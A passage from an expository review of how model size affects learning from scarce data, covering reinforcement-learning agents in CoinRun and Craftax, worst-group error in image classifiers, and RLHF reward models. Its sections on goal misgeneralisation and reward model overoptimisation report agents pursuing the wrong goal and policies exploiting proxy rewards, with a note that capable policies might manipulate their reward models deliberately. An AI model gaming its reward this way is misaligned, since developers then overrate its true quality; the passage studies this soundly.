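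Suppose ε is 0.1, L is 1 and d is 0.4, so that the bound is 0.9. A larger model that halves ε lowers the bound to 0.85, while a new training task that halves d lowers it to 0.5. In this example, recording the right new task lowers the bound far more than any increase in model size could.

Like the basic scaling law, the bound cannot represent a larger model that does worse because it overfits. It assumes that L is the same for every policy, including one that behaves erratically as soon as conditions change. Hidaoui and colleagues note that this assumption may fail where tasks differ abruptly in structure. Many dangerous situations differ in this way, since adding a single hazard to a familiar scene can make a good route fatal.

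### Model size when levels are unlimited

When a game can generate as many levels as the agent needs, compute becomes the limit, and developers can ask how to divide it between a larger model and more play. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in Starpilot, a space shooter from Procgen, and Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources, fights enemies and descends through a series of levels.

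They measured model size as M, the number of arithmetic operations spent on each frame during training, because parameter count is a poor guide to the cost of an image network. Total compute is then C = M × D, where D is the number of frames. For each of several compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes and found the best one. The best size followed

M = a × C^0.44 in Starpilot and M = a × C^0.43 in Craftax,

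with a different constant a for each game. A developer with ten times more compute should therefore use a model about 2.7 times larger and train it on about 3.7 times as many frames. For language models the exponent is usually put at about 0.5, which would increase both equally. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) gives a range of about 0.40 to 0.65 for Procgen games.

The formulas predicted reasonably well. At ten times the largest budget used for fitting, the predicted model size was 3% above the best size in Craftax and 31% above it in Starpilot, where the error reduced performance only slightly. An agent trained by following the formula at a still larger budget scored 54.0% in Craftax, compared with the previous published best of 20.6%. That agent played 135 billion frames, against 4 billion for the previous one, so the result is of little help when data is scarce.

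Zheng and colleagues mostly compared agents by Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Two agents play the same set of levels reserved for testing, and whichever scores higher on a level wins it. Elo rose much more predictably with compute than the average game score did. But Elo only ranks agents against one another, so an agent could raise its Elo by winning many levels narrowly while failing disastrously on a few more levels. For a safety-critical system, a measure that counts such failures would be more useful, even if it were less predictable.

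In Craftax, the ranking of two models also reversed twice as training compute increased, which the overall trend does not show. The larger model did better at 10^14 operations, the smaller one at three times that, and the larger one again at 10^15.

The researchers link this to ray interference, in which learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. An agent learns a skill mainly from the times it happens to use it. If it wins fights in half its games and finds the entrance to the dungeon in one game out of a hundred, it gets fifty times as many rewarded examples of fighting as of finding the entrance. Fighting improves first, and the time spent on it leaves fewer chances to find the entrance.

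In Craftax, fighting is optional on the first level because the way down to the dungeon is always open. Agents first learned to fight. Around the budget where the reversal occurs, they learned to enter the dungeon, which leads to more reward, and largely stopped fighting. Zheng and colleagues suggest that replacing one skill with another requires less capacity than keeping both. The smaller model could then benefit from seeing more frames for the same compute.

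The agents' success rates fit this account, since entering the dungeon became more common as fighting declined, but the researchers present it as a conjecture. One way to test it would be to keep the first dungeon closed until the agent had defeated enough enemies, as the game does on later levels, and see whether the reversal disappeared.

### Counting catastrophes

In the original CoinRun, an agent gets no reward whether it dies or runs out of time, so a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. For example, a cautious agent might solve 80% of new levels, run out of time on 15% and die on 5%, while a bolder one solves 88%, runs out of time on 2% and dies on 10%. The bolder agent would score higher but die twice as often.

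In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) counted catastrophes separately from acceptable failures. Their first experiments used five-by-five grids, each with one goal and one square of lava. The agent gained a point for reaching the goal and lost one for entering the lava. They treated entering the lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure.

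Ordinary DQN agents that performed perfectly in training still walked into lava on new grids, even after training on 1,000 grids. They had encountered lava many times and the rules never changed, so only the layout was new. More training grids might eventually solve the problem in an environment this small, since an earlier study of similar grids found perfect generalisation with 10,000.

Agents could also succeed more often without becoming safer. In one version of the game the agent saw the whole grid, and in another it saw only the squares around it until it had explored. Agents that saw the whole grid solved more of the new grids, but they entered lava about as often as agents with the limited view.

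Averaging the estimates of an ensemble of nine DQNs made catastrophes considerably rarer, and so did adding a danger classifier, trained separately on the agent's past actions to predict which would end in catastrophe. When the classifier flagged the agent's preferred action, the agent tried its next choice, and if it flagged every action, the episode ended.

With more than 100 training grids, agents that used the classifier solved fewer new grids than ordinary agents, probably because it blocked too many harmless moves. The classifier may still be worth using where a catastrophe is much worse than a delay, but it would be a bad choice for a system that cannot safely stop, such as a car in fast traffic.

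Kenton and colleagues used one network size for the grids and another for CoinRun. They did not vary the size within either, so the study cannot show whether a larger network would have entered lava less often. The ensemble had nine times as many parameters as one of its members, but they did not compare it with a single network of the same total size. Other researchers later made that comparison for Atari agents and language models.

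In CoinRun, similar methods barely helped. The researchers simplified the game so that lava was the only danger and trained five agents on each of several sets of 10 to 200 levels. Letting the five agents vote, or averaging their preferences, reduced deaths slightly with 10 levels and made no clear difference with more levels. Agents with dropout did worse than the ordinary agents.

The researchers suspect that timing explains the difference. On the grids, a fatal move leads straight into the lava. In CoinRun, an agent that makes a bad jump lands in the lava several steps later and cannot change course in the air. A classifier that recognises danger only at the last moment would be useless there, because the agent has to predict before it takes off whether a jump will go wrong.

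The ensemble was still useful as a warning system. The researchers combined the average of the five critics' estimates with their spread (how much the critics disagreed) and tested how well the result predicted a death within the next step or the next ten steps. For agents trained on 10 levels, including the spread clearly improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less over ten steps, and less for agents trained on 25 levels.

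The researchers propose using such warnings to call for human help. But the predictions were best one step before death, when a CoinRun agent is usually already in the air and too late to save. A useful warning would have to come before the jump, when disagreement was less informative.

### The coin that was always on the right

An agent can also learn the wrong goal and pursue it competently. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin.

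Some agents still touched the coin by accident because it often lay in their path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, while a program that chose randomly between running right and jumping right got it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from being better at staying alive.

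A hundred thousand levels is ten times as many as any Procgen game needed to close the performance gap between old and new levels. It did not help here because every level had the coin in the same place. Running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward, so nothing in training could favour one over the other.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it, and placing it randomly in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find the coin anywhere in a level even when its position in training varied only within the rightmost fifth.

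Other games needed more variety in their training levels. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A developer can't assume that a few unusual examples will always be enough.

In CoinRun, the agent's critic gave its highest value estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. The policy had learned something different from the critic. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, away from the area where the critic's estimates were highest. Comparing several critics might not reveal the critic's error, because critics trained on the same levels could all give high estimates near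 the wall.

None of these studies tested whether a larger network would be more likely to learn the intended goal. There is no obvious reason why it would be, since a network of any size can earn full reward in training by running right. Size could change which of the two goals is easier to learn, but the developer couldn't tell from the training levels or from new levels made by the same generator. To discover that the agent had learned the wrong goal, the developer would have to think of testing it with the coin somewhere else.

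## Image classifiers and under-represented groups

The coin was always in the same position in the CoinRun training levels, but collections of photographs usually include a few images that break their misleading patterns. In principle a classifier can learn from these exceptions, but a large network can also memorise them and learn nothing from them that helps with new images.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right label in the training data but has no causal link to it. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) give a medical example in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. Some models for detecting a collapsed lung relied on the presence of a chest drain, a treatment for the condition. These models did poorly on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis.

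### Waterbirds over land

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either forest or open water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear over the matching background. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the number of training images in each group:

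| | Over land | Over water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of the training images correctly but misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Driving logs may have a similar imbalance, with many hours of ordinary traffic and very few emergency manoeuvres.

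The test set has as many waterbirds over land as over water, so researchers can measure error on the rare groups properly. They report average error, weighting each group by its share of the training set, and worst-group error, the highest error rate in any group. A standard pretrained network, ResNet-50, classified every training image correctly and had an average test error of 2.7%, but its worst-group error was 40.0%.

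### Average and worst-group error move apart

That result came from a single network size. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested models of different sizes on Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The CelebA task is to decide whether a person has blond hair, and the misleading cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

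For CelebA, they trained ten-layer networks from scratch, with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network and computed between 1 and 10,000 random features from its output. They then trained a simple classifier with one weight per feature.

The experiments used reweighted training, which divides the loss on each image by its group's share of the data. This gives all four groups equal total weight, so one image of a waterbird over land counts about 62 times as much as one of a landbird over land.

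| Dataset | Model | Worst-group error in training | Worst-group error in testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Wide enough to fit every training image | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough features to fit every training image | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error improved with size on both datasets, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

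The two measures can diverge. Suppose a small and a large model each classify 1,000 new images with the same mix of groups as the Waterbirds training set.

| Group | Images | Small model's errors | Large model's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds over land | 730 | 73 | 7 |
| Landbirds over water | 38 | 4 | 11 |
| Waterbirds over land | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Waterbirds over water | 220 | 22 | 7 |
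| All | 1,000 | 101 | 31 |

Average accuracy rises from 90% with the small model to 97% with the large one, but accuracy on waterbirds over land falls from 83% to 50%. The large model makes 81 fewer errors on the common groups and 11 more on the rare ones.

### What there is to memorise

Sagawa and colleagues attribute the divergence to the number of images a model has to memorise. Suppose the bird's appearance predicts the correct label for 90% of the images in every group, while the background predicts it for 95% of the training set.

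| Situation | Relying on the background | Relying on the bird |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training: share of the data it gets wrong | 5% | 10% |
| Reweighted training: share of the weighted data it gets wrong | 50% | 10% |
| Large model: images left to memorise | 240 | About 480 |

A small model can't memorise much, so its training favours whichever cue leaves fewer errors. In ordinary training, that cue is the background. Reweighting makes the four groups count equally, and the background predicts the wrong label for two of them, so the bird is a much better cue.

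A large model can fit every training image whichever cue it uses, by memorising the images that the cue would misclassify. Reweighting then has almost no influence, because a loss close to zero stays close to zero when multiplied by 62. The outcome depends on which solution the training method tends to find, and Sagawa and colleagues argue that it tends to find the one that needs the least memorisation. In this dataset, the model does that by using the background and memorising 240 exceptions. Memorising the 56 waterbirds over land does not help it classify new ones.

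They proved a version of this for linear classifiers. Long training finds the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data with a given margin, and each memorised example makes the weights larger. When exceptions are at most one example in 2,001 and the misleading cue is much less noisy than the true one, a large enough classifier misclassifies at least two-thirds of its worst group. In a comparable setting, a small classifier with reweighting misclassifies less than a quarter of its worst group. These conditions are more extreme than in Waterbirds, where exceptions make up 5% of the data.

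Simulations with 3,000 artificial examples better support the explanation. Large models did worse on the worst group when exceptions were rare and the misleading cue was clearer than the true one. When the groups were equal in size, or noise replaced the misleading cue, large models did best.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons strongly affects a network's training performance on the exceptions but barely affects it on the common images. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) describes a simple model that learns the misleading cue first. Its remaining errors on the exceptions then push it towards the true cue, unless it can memorise the exceptions instead.

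Memorisation may not be the only explanation. Sagawa and colleagues note that a network might also favour a misleading cue because it is simpler than the true one, even if it is no less noisy.

### Discarding most of the data

If the explanation is right, removing images from the larger groups should help, because it removes the advantage of relying on the background. Cutting every Waterbirds group to 56 images leaves 224. A model that relies on the background then has to memorise 112 of them, while one that relies on the bird's appearance, at 90% accuracy, has to memorise only about 22.

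Sagawa and colleagues tried this on both datasets, keeping 4.6% of Waterbirds and 3.4% of CelebA. Larger models now had lower worst-group and average error. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced data had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 11.3% and 25.6% for the width-1 network with reweighting.

Discarding data still has a drawback in average accuracy. With ordinary training on all of CelebA, the widest network had an average error of only 4.6%, though its worst-group error was above 50%. That network would be the better choice where most cases are common and all errors are equally bad.

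The choice of which images to discard also matters. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes instead of the groups, which requires no knowledge of the backgrounds. On Waterbirds, they discarded about 70% of the landbirds at random, including most of the 184 pictured over water, and worst-group accuracy fell. On CelebA, it rose because every blond man stayed in the data. Showing the rarer class more often, instead of discarding images, worked badly on CelebA when training was long. The researchers think the network overfitted to the few blond men it saw repeatedly, which would resemble how language models overfit to repeated text.

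More data from a rare group does not always help either. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) points to cases where giving a subgroup a larger share of the training set had little or no effect, and proposes that the benefit depends on how distinct the subgroups are in the model's internal representation.

### When stronger regularisation backfires

As in the language-model experiments, weak regularisation seems to be part of the problem. The main Waterbirds experiment had no weight penalty. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong enough penalty, large reweighted models did better on the worst group than small ones. On CelebA, a penalty 1,000 times the default also helped the large models, but a small model still did best. They tried only two penalty strengths on CelebA because each new one required retuning the learning rate, so a better setting may exist.

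Strong regularisation can be seriously harmful when training does not account for groups. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO, which focuses on the group with the highest current loss. They used a ResNet-50 throughout, so the number of parameters did not change.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average error | Worst-group error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, standard penalty | 2.7% | 40.0% |
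| Ordinary, strong penalty | 4.3% | 78.7% |
| Group DRO, standard penalty | 2.6% | 23.1% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 3.4% | 15.4% |

A strongly regularised network can't fit every training image, so it misclassifies some. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so these errors fall mostly on the rare group. Group DRO prevents this, and the limit on memorisation then improves accuracy on the rare group.

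This complicates the advice that the hypothetical hospital should try stronger regularisation before a larger model. If the hospital trains its model to minimise the average loss, stronger regularisation could roughly double the errors on its rarest patients while leaving the average almost unchanged.

### Ordinary training and pretrained networks

Reweighting and group DRO need a group label for every training example. A hospital that doesn't know which misleading patterns its records contain can't supply those labels. Pham and colleagues therefore tested the effect of model size under ordinary training. They varied the depth and width of several families of image networks and of the language model BERT, and tested them on Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and a test of whether one sentence contradicts another.

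Increasing model size almost never raised error on the worst-performing group. Among pretrained networks on Waterbirds, the 152-layer ResNet had about 18% lower worst-group error than the 18-layer one. Larger pretrained models also did better on the sentence task, while size made little difference on CelebA. Networks trained from scratch neither improved nor got worse with size.

The training objective explains most of the apparent conflict with the 2020 study. Sagawa and colleagues also tried ordinary training, and worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. A small model trained this way already relies on the misleading cue, so increasing its size can do little further harm. Larger models did worse where reweighting had given a small model a fairly low worst-group error.

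Pham and colleagues' result is partly due to better pretraining, not size alone. They enlarged the pretrained network itself, and a larger one has probably learned a better description of birds before training on any of the 4,795 images. The 2020 Waterbirds experiment instead kept the pretrained network fixed and increased only the number of random features, which made memorisation easier but added no new information about birds.

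The studies also covered different ranges of model size. Pham and colleagues trained most of their networks until they fitted nearly all the training images. The models that did best in the 2020 study were too small to do that.

Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when group labels are unavailable, and group DRO when they are available. The first recommendation is reasonable, but those models can still perform very poorly on the worst-off group. On Waterbirds, Pham and colleagues list a worst-group error of about 61% for ordinary training, compared with 15.4% for group DRO.

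LaBonte and colleagues tested class balancing, which needs only class labels, by fine-tuning pretrained image networks with 3.4 million to 88 million parameters and several sizes of BERT. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally did better on the worst group, by up to 12 percentage points among those that fitted all their training data. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, increasing model size made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. When they repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with balanced classes, the benefit of size on Waterbirds grew. On CelebA, balancing improved worst-group accuracy at every size but did not change the trend with size.

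### Models pretrained on billions of images

Work from 2026 mostly starts from much larger pretrained models. *A²* (2026) examines whether a pretrained image model can filter out misleading cues through its attention, the mechanism that gives some parts of an image more weight than others. Among models pretrained without labels, smaller ones located the main object in an image better than larger ones. Locating the object should help with tasks like Waterbirds, where isolating the bird removes the misleading background, but how well a model does this does not directly measure its worst-group error.

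Larger models can still have a small advantage when the training method deals with the background directly. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a method that makes a model's internal representation less sensitive to backgrounds. The paper tests it on a harder version of Waterbirds, in which every training image shows the bird on its usual background. With CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, worst-group error was 9.4% for the smallest version and 6.0% for the largest.

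The benefit of size was less reliable in a broader survey. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-style models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. These models can sort images into classes described in words, so they needed no further training. In the hardest test, UrbanCars, models must classify a car as a city or country type. Both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can point to the wrong answer.

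| Test | Rank correlation with parameters | Rank correlation with training data | Average change in accuracy when only size grew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, average accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 points |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 points |
| UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 points |

The last column comes from 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. Sarridis and colleagues say that scaling reduces worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, but the evidence for harm is weak. Larger models did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, with changes from −48 to +35 points. The results vary so much that the average change of −4.2 points could easily be chance, especially as many comparisons share a model. Worst-group scores are also noisier than averages, as *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) shows for language tasks,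 because each group has only part of the test set. Still, a larger model was no safer a choice on UrbanCars in these comparisons, even though it was almost always better on ImageNet.

On images where both cues were misleading, accuracy correlated more strongly with the amount of training data (0.54) than with model size (0.16). Careful selection of the data seems to help too. Models trained on one filtered collection averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two sets of models also differed in design. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) finds that large CLIP models still rely on backgrounds, and recommends training images that show objects outside their usual settings.

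Larger pretrained image models usually do better on rare groups in Waterbirds, so larger models are not worse for these groups as a general rule. The benefit is unreliable in UrbanCars, where several misleading cues coincide. It isn't clear how much of this difference comes from the cues, because only the Waterbirds models had labelled examples to learn from.

The way developers choose between models may matter as much as size. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that some reliance on a spurious pattern can lower the loss on test data from the same source, so choosing by average performance can favour models that rely on it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), models tuned on average accuracy in several cases misclassified more than 90% of the group they did worst on. LaBonte and colleagues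 had better results when they chose the balancing method by its accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels. On all three datasets they tried, this led to the same choice as using accuracy on the worst group. This approach would not work for a group that is missing from the data.

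## Language models trained on limited human feedback or few problems

After pretraining a language model on text, developers usually train it further to give better answers. To do this, they need to know which answers people prefer, and human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. So data for this second stage may be scarce even when text is plentiful.

The usual way to stretch a small number of judgements is a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the network to predict the choice:

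probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores one point higher than another answer, about 73% of people should prefer A, and if it scores two points higher, 88% should. The language model, now called the policy, then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

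The reward model's score is a proxy for what people want, so training favours any answer that scores highly, including those the reward model overrates. When a control agent acts on its critic's errors, it usually records rewards that correct them, but in RLHF nothing corrects the score until someone collects new comparisons. Researchers use the term reward model overoptimisation for cases where the proxy score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

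### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true quality with human judges would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored each policy's answers with the gold model.

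Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters to increase the proxy score. With both optimisation methods, the average gold score first rose and then fell.

One prompt in the experiment was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of only −0.34. With 30,000 answers, it picked one about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model clearly makes mistakes too, and the experiment doesn't measure any gap between its scores and what people want.

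Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the optimised policy is than the original one to give its own answers. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they fitted these formulas for the gain in gold score, R:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n formula, chosen using results for up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

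Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to answers unlike any the proxy trained on. For example, longer answers may always be better within the training comparisons, so the proxy learns to reward length even where extra length no longer helps. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in quality, because if the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise with the same variance, both normally distributed, half of every gain in score would be a gain in true quality, and quality would never go down.

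Under reinforcement learning, the curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain there is β × d. The paper plots its coefficients without listing them, so this example uses invented values, with α equal to 1 for both reward models and β equal to 0.40 for the smaller one and 0.36 for the larger.

| KL divergence | True gain, smaller reward model | True gain, larger reward model |
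| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 1.79 (peak) | 2.06 |
| 35 | 1.71 | 2.13 (peak) |
| 100 | 0.79 | 1.71 |
| 148 | 0.01 | 1.22 |

Reducing β by a tenth raises the peak by 19% and moves it from a divergence of 20 to 35. The two reward models are almost equally good under light optimisation, and the larger one helps mainly when developers optimise heavily. In practice, developers would see only the proxy score, which keeps rising past the peak.

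### A larger reward model, a larger policy or more comparisons

RLHF involves two models, so "making the model bigger" could mean enlarging either one. Gao and colleagues found that the two choices have quite different effects.

| Change | Effect on the gold score |
| --- | --- |
| Larger reward model, same 90,000 comparisons | Higher peak and less overoptimisation |
| More comparisons, same reward model | Higher score and less overoptimisation, but almost no benefit below about 2,000 comparisons |
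| Larger policy, same reward model | Better answers from the start, less improvement from training, and a peak at almost the same divergence |

Using a larger reward model did no harm. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew.

Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Larger models improved faster above that threshold, but they did not start improving with much less data. Gao and colleagues note that some of their unpublished results contradict this shared threshold, so it may be specific to their setup.

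Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than collecting more. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. In pretraining, four passes over the same text help nearly as much as four times the text. The contrast may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers chose these numbers to fall on either side of the threshold.

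More surprisingly, the 6-billion-parameter policy overoptimised no more than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. The comparison covers only two policies, both far weaker than current ones. Gao and colleagues warned that their laws could break down once a policy is capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

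*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) also found that larger policies benefit less from a fixed reward model, and that larger reward models bring only modest gains in policy training.

### Collecting better feedback

Extra comparisons also have diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit from a simple model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of m such draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. A policy restricted to a KL divergence of K also can't gain more than √(2K) standard deviations. The largest possible gain therefore grows roughly as

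√(the smaller of log M and K)

Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about a quarter. The result also gives a stopping rule, in which the divergence a developer allows should grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units.

They tested the dependence on M with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The predicted curve fitted well, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. For the smallest reward model, the R² was 0.992 for the predicted curve and 0.990 for the logarithm. The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Larger datasets also covered more prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so some of the gain probably came from variety. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

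Collecting comparisons in stages helps because the reward model can learn from the policy's newer answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of collecting comparisons and then training the policy. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below its starting level at high divergence. By the fourth, it stayed positive, and it was highest when the reward model trained on comparisons from every round. Some overoptimisation remained, and most methods improved little after the third round.

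Reward models with 160 million parameters did better than those with 70 million in these experiments. At the smaller size, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was little better than using the latest one, but at the larger size it was nearly as good as retraining on all the comparisons. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, and found that the mismatch between them grew again at high divergence, which the average scores did not fully show.

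Many developers also penalise KL divergence during training, which Gao and colleagues found had much the same effect as stopping early. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall in quality as consistent across training methods and model sizes. With a KL penalty, however, true quality can level off instead of falling, as it did when Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026). Even so, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not real, so a developer watching only the proxy would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of about 1.7 to 3.

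Regularising the reward model is another option. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* traces overoptimisation mainly to internal representations whose magnitudes vary too widely, and proposes a constraint that keeps the rewards in each training batch centred on zero.

### Accurate reward models that train worse policies

Some newer reward models write a verdict on two answers instead of scoring each one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to compare short stories. They used these reward models to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on votes on Reddit stories.

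When the policy had 4 billion parameters, enlarging the reward model beyond that size still improved the stories, at least for reward models that gave a verdict immediately. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, but they produced a worse policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the policy and the reward model both had 4 billion parameters, the policy's Elo rating peaked at 961 with immediate verdicts. With reasoned verdicts, it peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the run.

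These results are not enough to conclude that reasoning makes reward models worse. The researchers trained the two kinds by different methods, and their gold model also gave immediate verdicts, which may have favoured policies trained in that format. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

Standard tests of reward models are a weak basis for choosing one. Kim, Kang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that scores on existing tests correlate only weakly with the quality of the policies trained with those models. Whether larger models appear better can also depend on the test. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on the same 26 million comparisons, averaged 67.5, 72.9, 69.5 and 73.3 on a test of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.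 When the task was to pick the most helpful or harmless answer from several, they scored 68.8, 72.1, 74.9 and 76.2. A developer who used only the first test might think that going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters made the model worse.

### Mathematics problems with checkable answers

For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program can replace the reward model. Persuasive wording can't make the program accept a wrong answer, but it checks only the final result and not the reasoning. The scarce data are then distinct problems of suitable difficulty.

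Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 problems. For each problem, a model wrote several solutions, and training made those that beat the group's average more likely. The researchers measured the error rate, L, on 500 unseen problems and fitted

log L = −k × log D + E

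k = K / (1 + N₀/N)

D is the amount of training data, N is the number of parameters, and E is a constant for each model size. The exponent k measures how much a model learns from additional data. It grows with model size but levels off at K. In one fit, to models of up to 32 billion parameters without instruction tuning, K was 0.163 and N₀ was 17 billion, which gives these values:

| Parameters | k | Relative fall in error when data doubles |
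| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 0.3% |
| 7 billion | 0.048 | 3.2% |
| 32 billion | 0.106 | 7.1% |
| 72 billion | 0.132 | 8.7% |
| No limit | 0.163 | 10.7% |

The fit predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's results well. The limit is less certain, because fitting the early part of each model's training instead gave a K of 0.135.

Larger models learned more from the same problems, although each increase in size helped less than the last. Part of the reason may be that a model learns nothing from a problem when its solutions are all right or all wrong, because then none scores above the average. If a model writes eight solutions to a problem and each has a 1% chance of being right, the group will contain both right and wrong solutions about 8% of the time. If each has a 30% chance, this rises to about 94%. On equally difficult problems, the stronger model therefore gets a mixed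 group it can learn from about twelve times as often.

Tan and colleagues tested what happens when problems are few by keeping the total amount of training fixed and repeating smaller sets of problems more often. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times caused overfitting. Problems can probably be repeated more than pretraining text because the model writes and trains on new solutions each time. The experiment didn't vary model size, so it provides little evidence on whether a larger model would overfit sooner.

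The improvement was also narrow. The models improved on other mathematics tests, but barely on programming or science questions. On logic puzzles, some larger models got worse as training continued, most noticeably those with 14 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues suggest that intensive training on mathematics interfered with other kinds of reasoning.

### Performance ceilings

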